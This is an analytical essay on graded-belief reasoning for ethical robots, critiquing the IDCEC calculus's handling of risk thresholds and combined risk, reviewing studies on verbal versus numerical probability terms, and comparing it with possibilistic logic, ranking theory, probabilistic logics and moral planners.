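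Now suppose the agent does not know whether anyone is on the side track. If q is the probability that someone is there, the expected net good of switching is 2 − q, which always exceeds the original threshold of 0.5. But with a stricter threshold of 1.9, the agent may switch only if q is below 0.1. Believing that someone is "unlikely" to be there does not settle whether q is that low.

One can avoid this calculation by grading the condition as a whole. Instead of estimating the expected net good, the agent asks how strongly it believes that the net good exceeds γ. Bringsjord and colleagues do this in their 2021 hospital scenario, where the adjudicator ends up believing at level 3 that the condition is not met. They specify the utility of destroying the building in advance: γ if there are attackers and no civilians inside, 0 if there are no attackers, and −γ if there are civilians. (Since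 the condition requires *more* than γ, the action would fail in all three cases as printed. Changing "more than" to "at least" would fix this.)

This approach can permit actions that are expected to do more harm than good. Suppose γ is 10 lives, and destroying a building has a 90 percent chance of saving 20 people and a 10 percent chance of killing 300 civilians. The net good probably exceeds γ, so the agent believes at level 2 ("likely") that the condition holds. But the expected net good is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −12 lives. Requiring a higher level of belief would rule out this case but not one with a 1 percent chance of killing 3,000 people, where the expected net good is about −10 lives. This problem is hard to see with the 2021 utilities because −γ is the same for one civilian as for 300.

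With a stray negation sign removed, the 2017 formalization of the doctrine treats an action as not forbidden if the axioms do not prove a duty to refrain from it, and treats the agent as not intending a bad effect if they do not prove that it does. An agent can therefore go ahead with an action that it thinks is probably forbidden, as long as it cannot prove this. For dangerous actions, a designer should require a proof that the action is permitted.

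### A risk limit for absolute duties

Some moral theories include absolute duties, such as the duty never to kill an innocent person, which no benefit can outweigh. If this duty ruled out every risk of killing someone, nobody would be allowed to drive a car. An obvious solution is to permit an action if its risk of violating the duty is at most, say, 5 percent.

In 2006, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem for this kind of limit. Suppose two actions each have an independent 4 percent risk of killing an innocent person. The risk that at least one of them kills someone is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8 percent, so the limit permits each action but forbids doing both. If each action is the only way to fulfill some other duty, the agent ought to do each of them but ought not to do both.

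An IDCEC agent would use a required belief level instead of a percentage. Suppose a probability of 96 percent is enough for level 3, and the agent may act only if it believes at level 3 that the action will kill nobody. Both actions pass. By the weakest-link rule, the agent also believes at level 3 that the two actions together will kill nobody, so the combination passes too and the conflict disappears.

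The conflict disappears only because the agent does not count the combined risk, which is still 7.8 percent. After fifty such actions, the probability that nobody has died is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13 percent, yet an agent planning all fifty would still consider it beyond reasonable doubt that nobody would die. The agent would do better to face the conflict than to resolve it with a false belief.

### Replies to the problem of combined risk

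A defender could say that the limit applies only to single actions. The risk of killing someone is much higher over a lifetime of driving than on any one trip, but few would conclude that people must at some point stop driving. And once an action has turned out to be harmless, an agent considering the next one faces only a 4 percent risk.

This answer is reasonable for an agent that makes one decision at a time. It is less convincing for planners, which choose many actions at once, and for a robot's designers, who in effect decide about thousands of actions when they release it. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) show how to extend ethical principles for judging single actions to plans. A risk limit for plans would forbid the pair of 4 percent actions, but splitting the plan in two would make both actions permissible again. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover a fixed unit, such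 as everything a robot does in a day.

A designer could also adjust the limit to the situation. If a robot performs fifty risky actions a day and the daily limit is 5 percent, each action may have a risk of at most 0.1 percent. The total risk then cannot exceed 5 percent, whether or not the risks are independent. This method also works with levels of belief strength if the designer reserves one level for propositions that are at least 99.9 percent probable, requires that level for each action and limits the number of actions.

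Adjusting the limit to the benefits is harder to defend. If a robot may accept a 1 percent risk of killing someone to save one person, and a 10 percent risk to save a hundred, it is weighing lives against each other. That may be right, but the duty is then no longer absolute.

Another option is to add duties of precaution, such as slowing down, sounding a horn or looking again. These take little time or effort, so they can apply even when harm is very unlikely. If slowing down reduces the risk at each of fifty doorways from 4 percent to 0.4 percent, the probability that nobody gets hurt rises from 13 to 82 percent. But a robot can nearly always go a little slower, so the designer still has to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk.

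The most promising reply is to use probabilities alongside levels. Bringsjord and colleagues say they have a richer version of IDCEC that includes the standard probability calculus, but they leave it out of the 2024 paper because they consider it overkill for their case studies. In such a system, a probability could be part of what an agent believes, while the level would express how strongly the agent believes it. A robot could reason about two risky actions as follows.

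1. It believes at level 2, from accident records, that each action has a 4 percent risk of killing someone.
2. It believes at level 2 that the risks are independent.
3. It believes at level 5, as a matter of mathematics, that two independent risks of 4 percent combine to 7.8 percent.
4. By the weakest-link rule, it believes at level 2 that the combined risk is 7.8 percent.

The robot now knows that the combination exceeds the 5 percent limit, and the proof shows where the figure comes from. It can also calculate expected harms and so compare the net good of an action with γ. The weakest-link rule is less of a problem here than when the robot applies it directly to the belief that nobody will die. Like the engineer's measurements for a bridge, the estimates do not all have to be exact.

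The robot would still need to know what to do when it believes a probability only at level 1 or has no probability at all. For a rare emergency like that of Flight 1549, there may be too few past cases to reliably estimate the probability of surviving a ditching. The robot would then have only belief levels to guide it, and its designers would have to decide in advance how cautious it should be.

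## Explaining belief levels to people

A robot with graded beliefs can report how strong they are, and the Rensselaer group expects people to understand words such as "likely" better than numbers. According to Bringsjord and colleagues, people very rarely use probabilities, and rarely use them correctly when they have to. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted a treatment of uncertainty that would be easy to use in products for the public. Giancola argues that people reason about other drivers with likelihoods, so robots that interact with people must model such reasoning.

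This argument combines three claims: people express uncertainty in words, they mean much the same by those words, and they reason with them according to IDCEC's rules. There is good evidence for the first claim, but much less for the other two.

### Why the car waited

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch how an agent could explain an action based on a belief φ. It first tells the user that believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ. If the user asks why, it cites whichever clause of the definition made φ more reasonable: a higher probability, a simpler proof or a smaller change to the background axioms. They did not develop the sketch further.

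Suppose a self-driving car waits at a green light because another car is accelerating toward its own red light. Under this method, the self-driving car would explain that believing the other car would run the light was more reasonable than believing it would not. If the explanation cites a probability, the passenger learns something useful, such as that most cars accelerating toward a red light run it. An explanation based on proof length tells the passenger only that one proof had fewer steps than another, which is no reason to expect a collision.

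The sketch doesn't work for precautions against improbable events. The car should wait even if the other car will probably stop. Believing that the other car will run the light is then less reasonable than believing that it will stop, so the explanation would be false. A good explanation also has to include the duty and how strong a belief must be to trigger it.

An IDCEC proof can supply most of this if the designer gives each duty a minimum belief level. In the following example, the duty to wait applies if the car believes at level −3 or higher that the other car will run the light.

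| Step in the proof | Level | Sentence for the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| The car on the left is accelerating toward a red light. | 4, from a percept | "I saw the car on the left speed up toward its red light." |
| If a car does this, it will run the light. | 2, from the background axioms | "A car that does this is likely to run the light." |
| The car on the left will run the light. | 2, by the weakest-link rule | "So it was likely to run the light." |
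| The duty to wait applies. | Minimum of −3 | "I wait unless it is evident that the other car will stop." |

The last sentence uses the mirror rule. The duty applies at every level except −4 and −5, where it is evident or certain that the other car will stop.

The passenger can now dispute a particular step, for example by objecting that many drivers speed up and then brake late. The weakest-link rule also shows which step limits the conclusion's strength. Here it is the generalization about drivers, so a better camera would not have strengthened the conclusion.

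These benefits come from the proof rather than the words. The car could attach "about 80 percent" to the generalization and still let the passenger inspect each step. Bringsjord and colleagues use the Monty Hall problem to argue for proofs, since a program that only answers "switch" is little help to someone who thinks staying is right. But the argument they want the program to give is stated in probabilities.

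### Speakers prefer words, listeners prefer numbers

People tend to express uncertainty in words. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) explains that words seem more natural to people, while exact numbers can suggest more precision than the speaker has. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) cites a study of US National Weather Service tweets in which 99.9 percent of the probabilistic forecasts used words.

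However, in several cited studies, people preferred to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. When a robot explains itself, the person receives the information. The preference for words therefore supports making robots understand "likely" when people use it, but gives little reason for robots to use the word themselves.

Words can also make a speaker less accountable. If a robot reports an 80 percent chance in each of 1,000 cases, an auditor can check whether the event happened in about 800 of them. If the robot says only that the event is "likely", the auditor first has to decide how often a likely event should happen. Words can imply advice as well. "There is some chance that somebody is inside" sounds like a warning, while "it is unlikely that somebody is inside" sounds like permission to go ahead, though both could describe a 10 percent probability.

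### Jurors and reasonable doubt

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite only a 1991 article by D. H. Kaye and Jonathan Koehler, "Can Jurors Understand Probabilistic Evidence?", to show that laypeople have difficulty with raw probabilities. Jurors often have to combine a statistic with other information, which is harder than understanding a single number. Suppose the culprit left blood of a type that one person in 1,000 has. The suspect has this type, but 10,000 other people could also have committed the crime. About ten of them will have the same type, so on this evidence alone the probability that the suspect is guilty is about 1 in 11. A juror might wrongly conclude that the probability of innocence is 1 in 1,000.

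Replacing the number with a word does not prevent this mistake. A juror who hears that an innocent person is "overwhelmingly unlikely" to match may conclude that the suspect is overwhelmingly unlikely to be innocent. Telling the juror that about ten other people match would probably help more.

IDCEC also takes its name for level 3, "beyond reasonable doubt", from the courts. Courts generally avoid defining the phrase as a probability, but one can derive a figure from William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If it is a hundred times as bad, the figure is about 99 percent. A person who hears that a doorway is clear "beyond reasonable doubt" could therefore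 reasonably take the risk of error to be 9 percent or 1 percent.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has tried to solve this problem by giving each of its terms a fixed range of probabilities. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested whether readers understood the terms as intended. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC had in mind, and the lowest and highest values it could have meant.

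One group received no guidance, while another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The table below shows the share of volunteers whose lowest and highest values both fell within the IPCC's range.

| Term | IPCC's range | No guidance | Table available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 8% | 16% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | 40% | 42% |
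| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% | 8% |

This is a strict test, since a single value outside the range counts against the reader. But about half the volunteers in each group missed by much more, giving only values above 10 percent for "very unlikely". Readers did best with "more likely than not", the name of level 1 in IDCEC, perhaps because the phrase itself indicates where the range begins, although its range is also the widest.

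Most of the volunteers also put some of the terms in the wrong order, with an average of 1.8 reversals per person without guidance and 1.7 with the table. These reversals are a problem even if, as a defender of levels could argue, IDCEC needs people to agree only on the order of the words and not on their probabilities. The wording of the sentences may explain some of the reversals. Budescu and colleagues reworded four sentences to use each term equally often, which left some with double negatives, such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant" warming. A robot can avoid such sentences by using the mirror rule to restate "it is unlikely that the doorway is not clear" as "it is likely that the doorway is clear".

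IDCEC's own terms might cause more confusion about which levels are stronger. "Evident" is a level above "beyond reasonable doubt", but a listener who knows the second phrase from criminal trials could easily assume the reverse.

A later study covered 25 samples of readers in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. Budescu reports that in every sample, readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Choosing ranges that fit ordinary usage helped somewhat. When the researchers derived new ranges from American responses and applied them to Australian and British readers, about 40 percent of those readers' interpretations fell within the new ranges, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's.

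### Putting the number next to the word

Printing the range in the sentence works better than providing a table. In the 17-language study, readers who saw phrases such as "very likely (greater than 90%)" came closer to the intended meanings and distinguished the terms more clearly. Their interpretations also varied less between languages, which would matter to a company selling the same robot in several countries.

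Mandel and Irwin tested whether a probability word adds anything when a number accompanies it. They gave 1,202 people in the United States and Canada an imaginary intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. The report said it was likely, or unlikely, that half of them would survive (or die). NATO defines "likely" as 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" as 10 to 40 percent. All participants in the comparison below had first seen a table with these definitions.

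| What the report contained | Best estimate within NATO's range | Best estimate of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

Including the word did no harm here, but readers got the probability from the number. With words alone, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50 percent. Some of the answers near 50 percent probably mean "I don't know", since 11 percent of the word-only group gave about 50 percent as their lowest, highest and best estimate. The scenario may have contributed too, because the forecast was about *half* of the civilians, and some readers may have confused that proportion with the probability.

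The results in the other two groups are less impressive than they look, because 31 percent of these participants gave an estimate outside the correct range even though they could see it. The experiment also measured only whether people understood the forecast, not whether they made better decisions with it.

Another result is especially relevant to IDCEC, which ranks its words without assigning them probabilities. Some participants in the word-only condition saw NATO's five terms in order but without the numbers. Their best estimates did not differ significantly from those of participants who saw the full table of definitions. Both groups' estimates were much worse than those of participants who saw a number in the sentence itself.

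Words can even make numbers less effective. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2016 experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the risks of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risks when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated them much more when the number came with the word "common".

The waiting car should therefore give its passenger a range, such as "a 70 to 90 percent chance", but an IDCEC level alone does not provide one. If the designer has measured how often beliefs at level 2 turn out to be correct, the car can report the result. Without such measurements, an invented range would be worse than the plain word, because it would suggest evidence that the car does not have.

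### Graded medical statements

Physicians often grade their diagnoses, for example by writing that a patient "probably" has hepatitis. *A Modal Representation of Graded Medical Statements*, by Krieger and Schulz, presents a logic with a separate operator for each such word. It resembles IDCEC in this respect, but ties each word to an interval of probabilities. Krieger gives these intervals in *Capturing Graded Knowledge and Uncertainty in a Modalized Fragment of OWL*.

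| Word | Interval |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 0.9 to 1 |
| Likely | 0.7 to 1 |
| Not excluded | 0.1 to 1 |
| Unlikely | 0 to 0.3 |
| Excluded | 0 to 0.1 |

Krieger and Schulz use intervals because equally well-trained physicians differ in skill and have good and bad days. "Confirmed" means, roughly, that 95 percent of patients with the same symptoms have the disease, give or take 5 percentage points.

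The intervals justify some of the rules directly. The interval for "confirmed" lies inside the interval for "likely", so a confirmed diagnosis is also a likely one. The 2017 system, by contrast, needed several doubtful conditions to prove that higher levels include lower ones. The mirror rule also follows from the intervals, since a probability of at least 0.7 for a disease means a probability of at most 0.3 for its absence.

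People can also use the numbers to find bad rules. One of Krieger and Schulz's rules leads from "it is confirmed that the patient has A or B" to "A is confirmed or B is confirmed". Suppose a patient has disease A with probability 0.45, disease B with probability 0.45, and never both. "A or B" has probability 0.9 and is confirmed, but neither disease is even likely. IDCEC's weakest-link rule does not permit this inference, because neither disease follows from "A or B".

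The weakest-link rule does not pass the same test. If a conclusion needs one premise that is confirmed and another that is likely, the rule makes the conclusion likely. But if the premises are independent and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the probability that both are true is only 0.63, which is below the minimum for "likely". Krieger and Schulz leave open which rule to use in such cases. Krieger considers multiplying the limits of the intervals but prefers to use the ranking of the words, partly because multiplication would keep producing new intervals that match none of the words. He accepts that a fixed set of words can give only approximate results.

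### Do people reason as the calculus does?

In the Linda problem, people often rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", which violates the rules of IDCEC as well as those of probability. If an agent believes at level 2 that Linda is a feminist bank teller, it can conclude by the weakest-link rule, also at level 2, that she is a bank teller. Bringsjord and colleagues cite the problem against probabilities, but it is no reason to think that people reason with levels instead.

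People also combine reports differently from the calculus. In eight studies with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig's *Combining Probability Forecasts* examined what people conclude when several advisers give the same forecast. If two advisers call an event "likely", people tend to conclude that it is "very likely". If both advisers give a number, people usually average the numbers, so two forecasts of 60 percent remain 60 percent. Teigen (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, describes the same effect in the other direction, where two forecasts of "rather unlikely" lead people to conclude "quite unlikely". According to Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, the researchers tested several explanations but found no strong evidence for any of them.

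In IDCEC, two arguments at level 2 for the same conclusion still give level 2. This is closer to how people combine numerical forecasts than to how they combine verbal ones. People can be right to treat several verbal forecasts as stronger evidence than one, since the sources may be independent, but the difference can cause misunderstandings. If a robot tells someone that its camera and its scanner each make it likely that a corridor is blocked, the listener may conclude that this is very likely, while the robot believes only that it is likely. The robot should therefore report its overall level, not just the level of each argument.

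The group has discussed the match with human reasoning most directly for the suppression task, which the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989. Participants learn that Mary will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. Most conclude that she will study late. When they also learn that she will study late if the library stays open, most no longer conclude this, although it still follows from the first two statements.

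Giancola and colleagues (2022) make the task harder by replacing the second statement with "Mary's mother knows that Mary's father knows that Mary has an essay to finish". Since whatever an agent knows is true, a prover can remove the two layers of knowledge and derive that Mary has an essay to finish. An ideal agent that is certain of the premises is then certain that she will study late. Giancola and colleagues expect most people to reject this conclusion, as most did in Byrne's version.

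They call their approach "AI adequate", but will not consider it cognitively adequate until experiments with people agree with its results. They leave such experiments to cognitive scientists, and add that their calculus could model any outcome. This flexibility is useful for simulating people, but it means no outcome could count against the calculus as a description of human reasoning.

The answer most people give can be correct by the rules of IDCEC if they interpret the premises differently. The remark about the library may suggest that it could be closed. They would then believe that Mary will study late if she has an essay *and* the library is open. If they have no idea whether the library will be open, they believe at level 0 that it will be. By the weakest-link rule, they also believe at level 0 that Mary will study late, which amounts to answering that she may or may not.

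A real test would have to fix the interpretation and the levels in advance. Researchers could tell participants that each doorway on a route is likely to be clear, then ask them to choose a word for the whole route. If people reason by the weakest-link rule, they will choose "likely" whether the route has one doorway or fourteen. If they choose weaker words for longer routes, they do not reason by this rule, and a robot that calls a fourteen-doorway route "likely" to be clear will mislead them about how it reached that conclusion.

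## Other ways to give an ethical reasoner uncertainty

Logicians and AI researchers have developed many other systems for reasoning with uncertain beliefs. In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left the comparison with these systems to future work. One example shows the main differences.

A delivery robot has to decide whether a path is clear of people. Half of all paths have somebody on them. The robot's camera is wrong 1 percent of the time and its laser scanner 10 percent of the time, whether or not anybody is there. Their errors are independent.

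Suppose the camera reports a clear path and the scanner reports a person. If somebody is there, the camera is wrong and the scanner is right, so the probability of these reports is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If nobody is there, the camera is right and the scanner is wrong, so the probability is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. The probability that somebody is on the path is therefore 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8 percent. If both sensors report a clear path, the same calculation gives about 0.1 percent. IDCEC assigns level 4 to every percept, so the robot believes at level 4 that the path is clear if both sensors report a clear path, and faces a tie if they disagree.

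### Ranks that take the minimum and ranks that add

Possibilistic logic, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade have developed since the 1980s, most closely resembles IDCEC's levels. The designer gives each formula a weight between 0 and 1 as its minimum certainty. Only the order of the weights matters, so IDCEC's levels 1 to 5 would work just as well. A proof is as strong as its weakest premise, and a conclusion with several proofs gets the weight of its strongest proof.

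Possibilistic logic differs from IDCEC mainly in how it handles contradictions. IDCEC checks the premises of each step separately, which does not prevent explosion over two steps. Possibilistic logic instead computes one threshold for the whole set of beliefs, which is the highest level such that the beliefs at or above it contradict each other. The agent then ignores every belief at or below the threshold.

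Suppose the camera's reports have level 3 and the scanner's have level 2. If the camera reports a clear path and the scanner reports a person, the beliefs at level 2 and above are contradictory, but those at level 3 and above are not. The threshold is 2, so the robot believes at level 3 that the path is clear. With five levels, a program needs at most three consistency checks to find the threshold, although in full first-order logic a check may never finish.

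The disadvantage is that the robot also loses every unrelated belief at level 1 or 2, such as the belief that its parcel is fragile. Specialists call this the drowning problem, and some variants of the logic avoid it by keeping beliefs that aren't involved in any contradiction. In possibilistic logic, agreeing reports also don't combine into a stronger belief. If three more scanners report a person, the robot still believes at level 3 that the path is clear.

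In the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, agreement does strengthen belief. The theory ranks every possible situation by how surprising it would be, with 0 for no surprise and higher ranks for more surprise. A proposition has the rank of the least surprising situation in which it is true. An agent believes a proposition if its negation has a rank above 0, and the higher that rank, the firmer the belief.

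The ranks of independent surprises add. Suppose a camera error has rank 2, a scanner error has rank 1, and the robot initially has no opinion about the path. If both sensors report a clear path, somebody can be there only if both are wrong, which has rank 2 + 1 = 3. The robot therefore believes with firmness 3 that the path is clear. If the camera reports a clear path but the scanner reports a person, either the camera is wrong (rank 2) or the scanner is (rank 1). The robot still believes that the path is clear, but only with firmness 2 − 1 = 1. If two more scanners also report a person, a clear path would require three scanner errors, which have rank 3. The robot then believes with firmness 3 − 2 = 1 that somebody is there.

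These results match the probabilities well if each rank stands for a factor of ten. The odds that the path is clear are 891 to 1 if both sensors report that it is, and 11 to 1 if only the camera does. But adding ranks requires more information than ordering them, because the designer has to know that one camera error is as surprising as two scanner errors. Spohn and Matthias Hild showed how to measure ranks, up to the choice of unit, by observing how an agent gives up its beliefs one after another.

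Ranking theory does not help with long arguments. The belief that fourteen doorways are all clear is false if any one is blocked, and a single blocked doorway is the least surprising way for it to be false. If a blocked doorway has rank 1, the robot believes with firmness 1 that each doorway is clear and, as under the weakest-link rule, believes just as firmly that the whole route is clear.

Neither system has belief operators in its basic form, but researchers can add them. *Modeling Uncertainty in First-Order Logic* (Núñez, Scheutz and colleagues, 2013) mentions a 1999 logic by Boldrin and Saffiotti that uses possibility theory to represent and merge the partial beliefs of several agents. In ranking theory, a designer can give each agent its own ranks in every possible situation, so that the robot's ranks also cover what a pedestrian believes.

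### Probabilities in first-order logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that their 2017 system could take its probabilities from a logic that Joseph Halpern published in 1990. Halpern uses probabilities over things to interpret statements about a randomly chosen case, such as "the camera is right in 99 percent of cases." He uses probabilities over possible worlds for statements about a particular case, such as "this path is probably clear," and shows how to combine both in one logic. The robot needs both because its data are statistics but its decision concerns one path.

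The designer supplies formulas about probabilities and does not have to specify every number. For example, the robot can bound the risk of a collision even if nobody knows whether the two sensors' errors are independent. Both sensors are wrong on at most 1 percent of occupied paths, because the camera is wrong on only 1 percent, and both are right on at least 89 percent of clear paths. If both report a clear path, the probability that somebody is there is therefore at most 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.89), or about 1.1 percent. But if the designer leaves out how often paths are occupied, the robot can prove nothing useful from the reports.

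Halpern showed that these logics are too expressive to have a complete proof system in general, but he gave complete systems for special cases. The 1990 logic also has only one set of degrees of belief, so it cannot distinguish the robot's beliefs from a pedestrian's.

A robot also has to update its probabilities as it moves and takes new readings. Fahiem Bacchus, Halpern and Hector Levesque showed how to do this in 1999 by adding noisy sensors to the situation calculus, a first-order theory of actions and change in which a situation is a history of actions. The robot gives a weight to each situation it might be in, and the designer writes an axiom for each sensor to specify how likely each reading is in each situation. After a reading, the robot multiplies every weight by the likelihood of that reading. Its degree of belief in a proposition is the total weight of the situations where it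 is true, divided by the total weight of all situations.

In the example, the occupied and the clear path each start with weight 0.5. When the camera reports a clear path, their weights become 0.005 and 0.495. When the scanner does too, they become 0.0005 and 0.4455, which gives the same 0.1 percent risk as before that the path is occupied. Unlike IDCEC, in which a belief keeps its level until the agent can prove that it no longer holds that belief, the calculus also models how the risk changes over time. If somebody steps onto a clear path with probability 0.02 each second, the risk a second later is 2.1 percent. The calculus treats unreliable actions similarly, such as when a robot tries to move one meter but may move slightly more or less.

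In exchange, the designer has to supply initial weights, the likelihood of every reading and the possible effects of every action. The 1999 version describes a single agent, so to add a pedestrian's beliefs, the designer would need another set of weights for the pedestrian in every situation.

### Support for and against

In Dempster-Shafer theory, evidence can support a proposition to some degree without supporting its negation to the remaining degree. In the "uncertain logic" of Núñez and colleagues, every formula has an interval [α, β]. The number α is the support for the formula, 1 − β is the support for its negation, and β − α is uncommitted. A robot that has never looked at a path can give "the path is clear" the interval [0, 1], and one with evenly balanced evidence can give it [0.5, 0.5]. IDCEC assigns level 0 in both cases.

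Suppose the camera works 98 percent of the time and otherwise gives a random answer, which makes it wrong 1 percent of the time. The scanner works 80 percent of the time. If both report a clear path, the reports fail to support "clear" only if neither sensor is working, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004. The interval for "clear" is therefore [0.996, 1].

If the camera reports a clear path and the scanner reports a person, they cannot both be working. Dempster's rule of combination excludes that case and leaves three others: only the camera works (0.196), only the scanner works (0.016) or neither works (0.004). Dividing each probability by their sum gives "clear" the interval [0.91, 0.93].

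The robot does not need to know how often paths are occupied, which is useful when that frequency is unknown. When it is known, ignoring it can be dangerous. If 99 percent of paths are occupied, the probability that somebody is on the path is still about 10 percent after both sensors report it clear, but the interval's upper bound is 0.4 percent.

Núñez and colleagues reject Dempster's rule for the logical connectives because it gives "φ and ψ" the same values as "φ or ψ". Their rule for "and" takes the smaller of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds, and their rule for "or" takes the larger of each. They treat "every" as a long "and" over a finite list of things, and "some" as a long "or". "Every doorway is clear" therefore has the same support as the least supported claim that a particular doorway is clear, however many doorways there are.

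These rules have some odd consequences. If "clear" has the interval [0.5, 0.5], so does "clear and not clear", although a contradiction has probability 0. With conditionals, if φ has the interval [α₁, β₁] and "if φ, then ψ" has [α, β], the support α₂ for ψ must satisfy α = max(1 − β₁, α₂). A premise at exactly 0.6 and a conditional at exactly 0.9 therefore give ψ a support of 0.9, as if the premise were certain. If those two numbers were probabilities, the probability of ψ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The logic also has no belief operators, so it cannot express what the robot thinks a pedestrian believes.

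The table below shows the results for the example.

| System | What the designer supplies | Both sensors report a clear path | Only the camera does |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDCEC | Nothing beyond the percepts | Clear at level 4 | Tie at level 4 |
| Possibilistic logic | A level for each sensor | Clear at level 3 | Clear at level 3, but other beliefs at levels 1 and 2 are lost |
| Ranking theory | A rank for each error and for an occupied path | Clear with firmness 3 | Clear with firmness 1 |
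| Halpern's logic | Error rates and how often paths are occupied | 99.9% clear | 92% clear |
| Noisy situation calculus | The same, plus the effects of actions | 99.9% clear, falling over time | 92% clear, falling over time |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | How often each sensor works | 99.6% to 100% clear | 91% to 93% clear |

### Probabilities in moral decisions

*Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2012) describes an early program that used probabilities for moral reasoning. It combines a logic program that generates possible decisions with P-log, a language for probabilistic reasoning. The combined program discards decisions that violate fixed constraints, computes the probabilities of the consequences, and applies preference rules to choose among the remaining decisions.

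In one of their trolley cases, five people on the track may help each other escape. Each gets help with probability 0.6. Anyone without help dies, and anyone with help still dies with probability 0.4. Each person therefore dies with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and all five die with probability 0.64⁵, or 0.107. The program multiplies this by five and gets 0.54. This is less than the one death that throwing the switch would cause, so the program chooses to watch. If the chance of dying despite help is 0.6 instead of 0.4, all five die with probability 0.254, and the program throws the switch.

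But the program counts only the outcome in which all five people die and leaves out the much more likely outcomes in which one to four die. The expected number of deaths from watching is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, so a program that compares deaths should throw the switch in both cases. Exact probabilities did not prevent this mistake, because the designer has to choose which outcomes to count.

Han and colleagues also model a jury deciding whether a man, Ian, deliberately pushed somebody off a bridge. The program returns "guilty beyond reasonable doubt" if the probability of a deliberate push is above 0.95, and "not guilty" if it is below 0.6. If Ian was not running and the bridge was not slippery, the probability is 0.97. If the jury knows only that the bridge was not slippery, the probability is about 0.8, so the program gives no verdict. The program turns probabilities into a few ranked attitudes,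 including withholding. However, it represents intention only as a value of a random variable, so it cannot reason about what Ian believed the other man intended.

### Planning with several moral theories

Many later systems choose the action with the highest expected utility. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an idea from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson. An agent imagines looking back on its decision from every possible outcome and asks whether it should have decided differently. Suppose it can either take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. It can defend tossing the coin even if it loses, because it had a good chance of something much better, but it cannot defend taking the apple.

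In their formal version, an outcome of action A counts against an outcome of action B if B's outcome violates a moral theory that A's outcome does not, and B was more likely than A to violate that theory. An action's *non-acceptability* is the total probability of its outcomes that face such an objection, added up over the theories. The agent chooses the action with the lowest non-acceptability.

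*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to plans with many steps. A plan here specifies an action for every state and time.

1. Starting from the initial state, it explores possible futures. For each state and time, it stores the expected results of the available plans according to each moral consideration, such as one person's welfare or a ban on stealing.
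2. It drops any plan that another plan matches on every consideration and beats on at least one. It can also drop plans that exceed a cost budget.
3. When no promising futures remain to explore and the values have settled, it lists every possible history of each remaining plan, with its probability.
4. It compares these histories using the two conditions above and chooses the plan with the lowest non-acceptability. If several tie, it takes the cheapest.

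The people responsible for the system can rank the theories or treat them as equal. An objection based on a lower-ranked theory does not count against a plan that is better under a higher-ranked theory.

Their case study concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla. His next delivery arrives in 200 minutes. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal dies with probability 0.6, and Carla would die with probability 0.1 if he took hers. The planner gave the following results.

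| Theories | Plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equally ranked | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steal | 0 |
| Both equally ranked, plus a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, then Carla's welfare | Steal and leave a large sum | 0.147 |

Stealing instead of waiting raises Hal's expected utility from −10.21 to −8.93 and lowers Carla's from 0 to −1.10, so the total improves only slightly. Kolker and colleagues suggest that compensation lowers non-acceptability, but the last run also ranks Carla's welfare below Hal's, so compensation may not explain the whole difference.

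The planner took at most 77 milliseconds per run on a laptop, but the problem has only 286 combinations of state and time. The number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

The method adds up the probabilities of objections without weighting them by seriousness, which causes trouble for the delivery robot. Suppose its sensors disagree, so that driving on has an 8 percent chance of hitting somebody, while waiting is certain to make the parcel late. One theory forbids hitting people and another forbids late deliveries. If they rank equally, driving has a non-acceptability of 0.08 and waiting has 1, so the robot drives. If the ban on hitting people ranks first, the robot waits, but it would also wait if the risk were one in a million. A single theory that assigns suitable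 utilities to both harms avoids this, but it brings back the need to compare a life with a late parcel.

Even so, the planner can choose a plan when people disagree about which moral theory is right, which IDCEC does not do. But the planner does not represent what other agents believe, and Carla appears in the model only as someone who may live or die.

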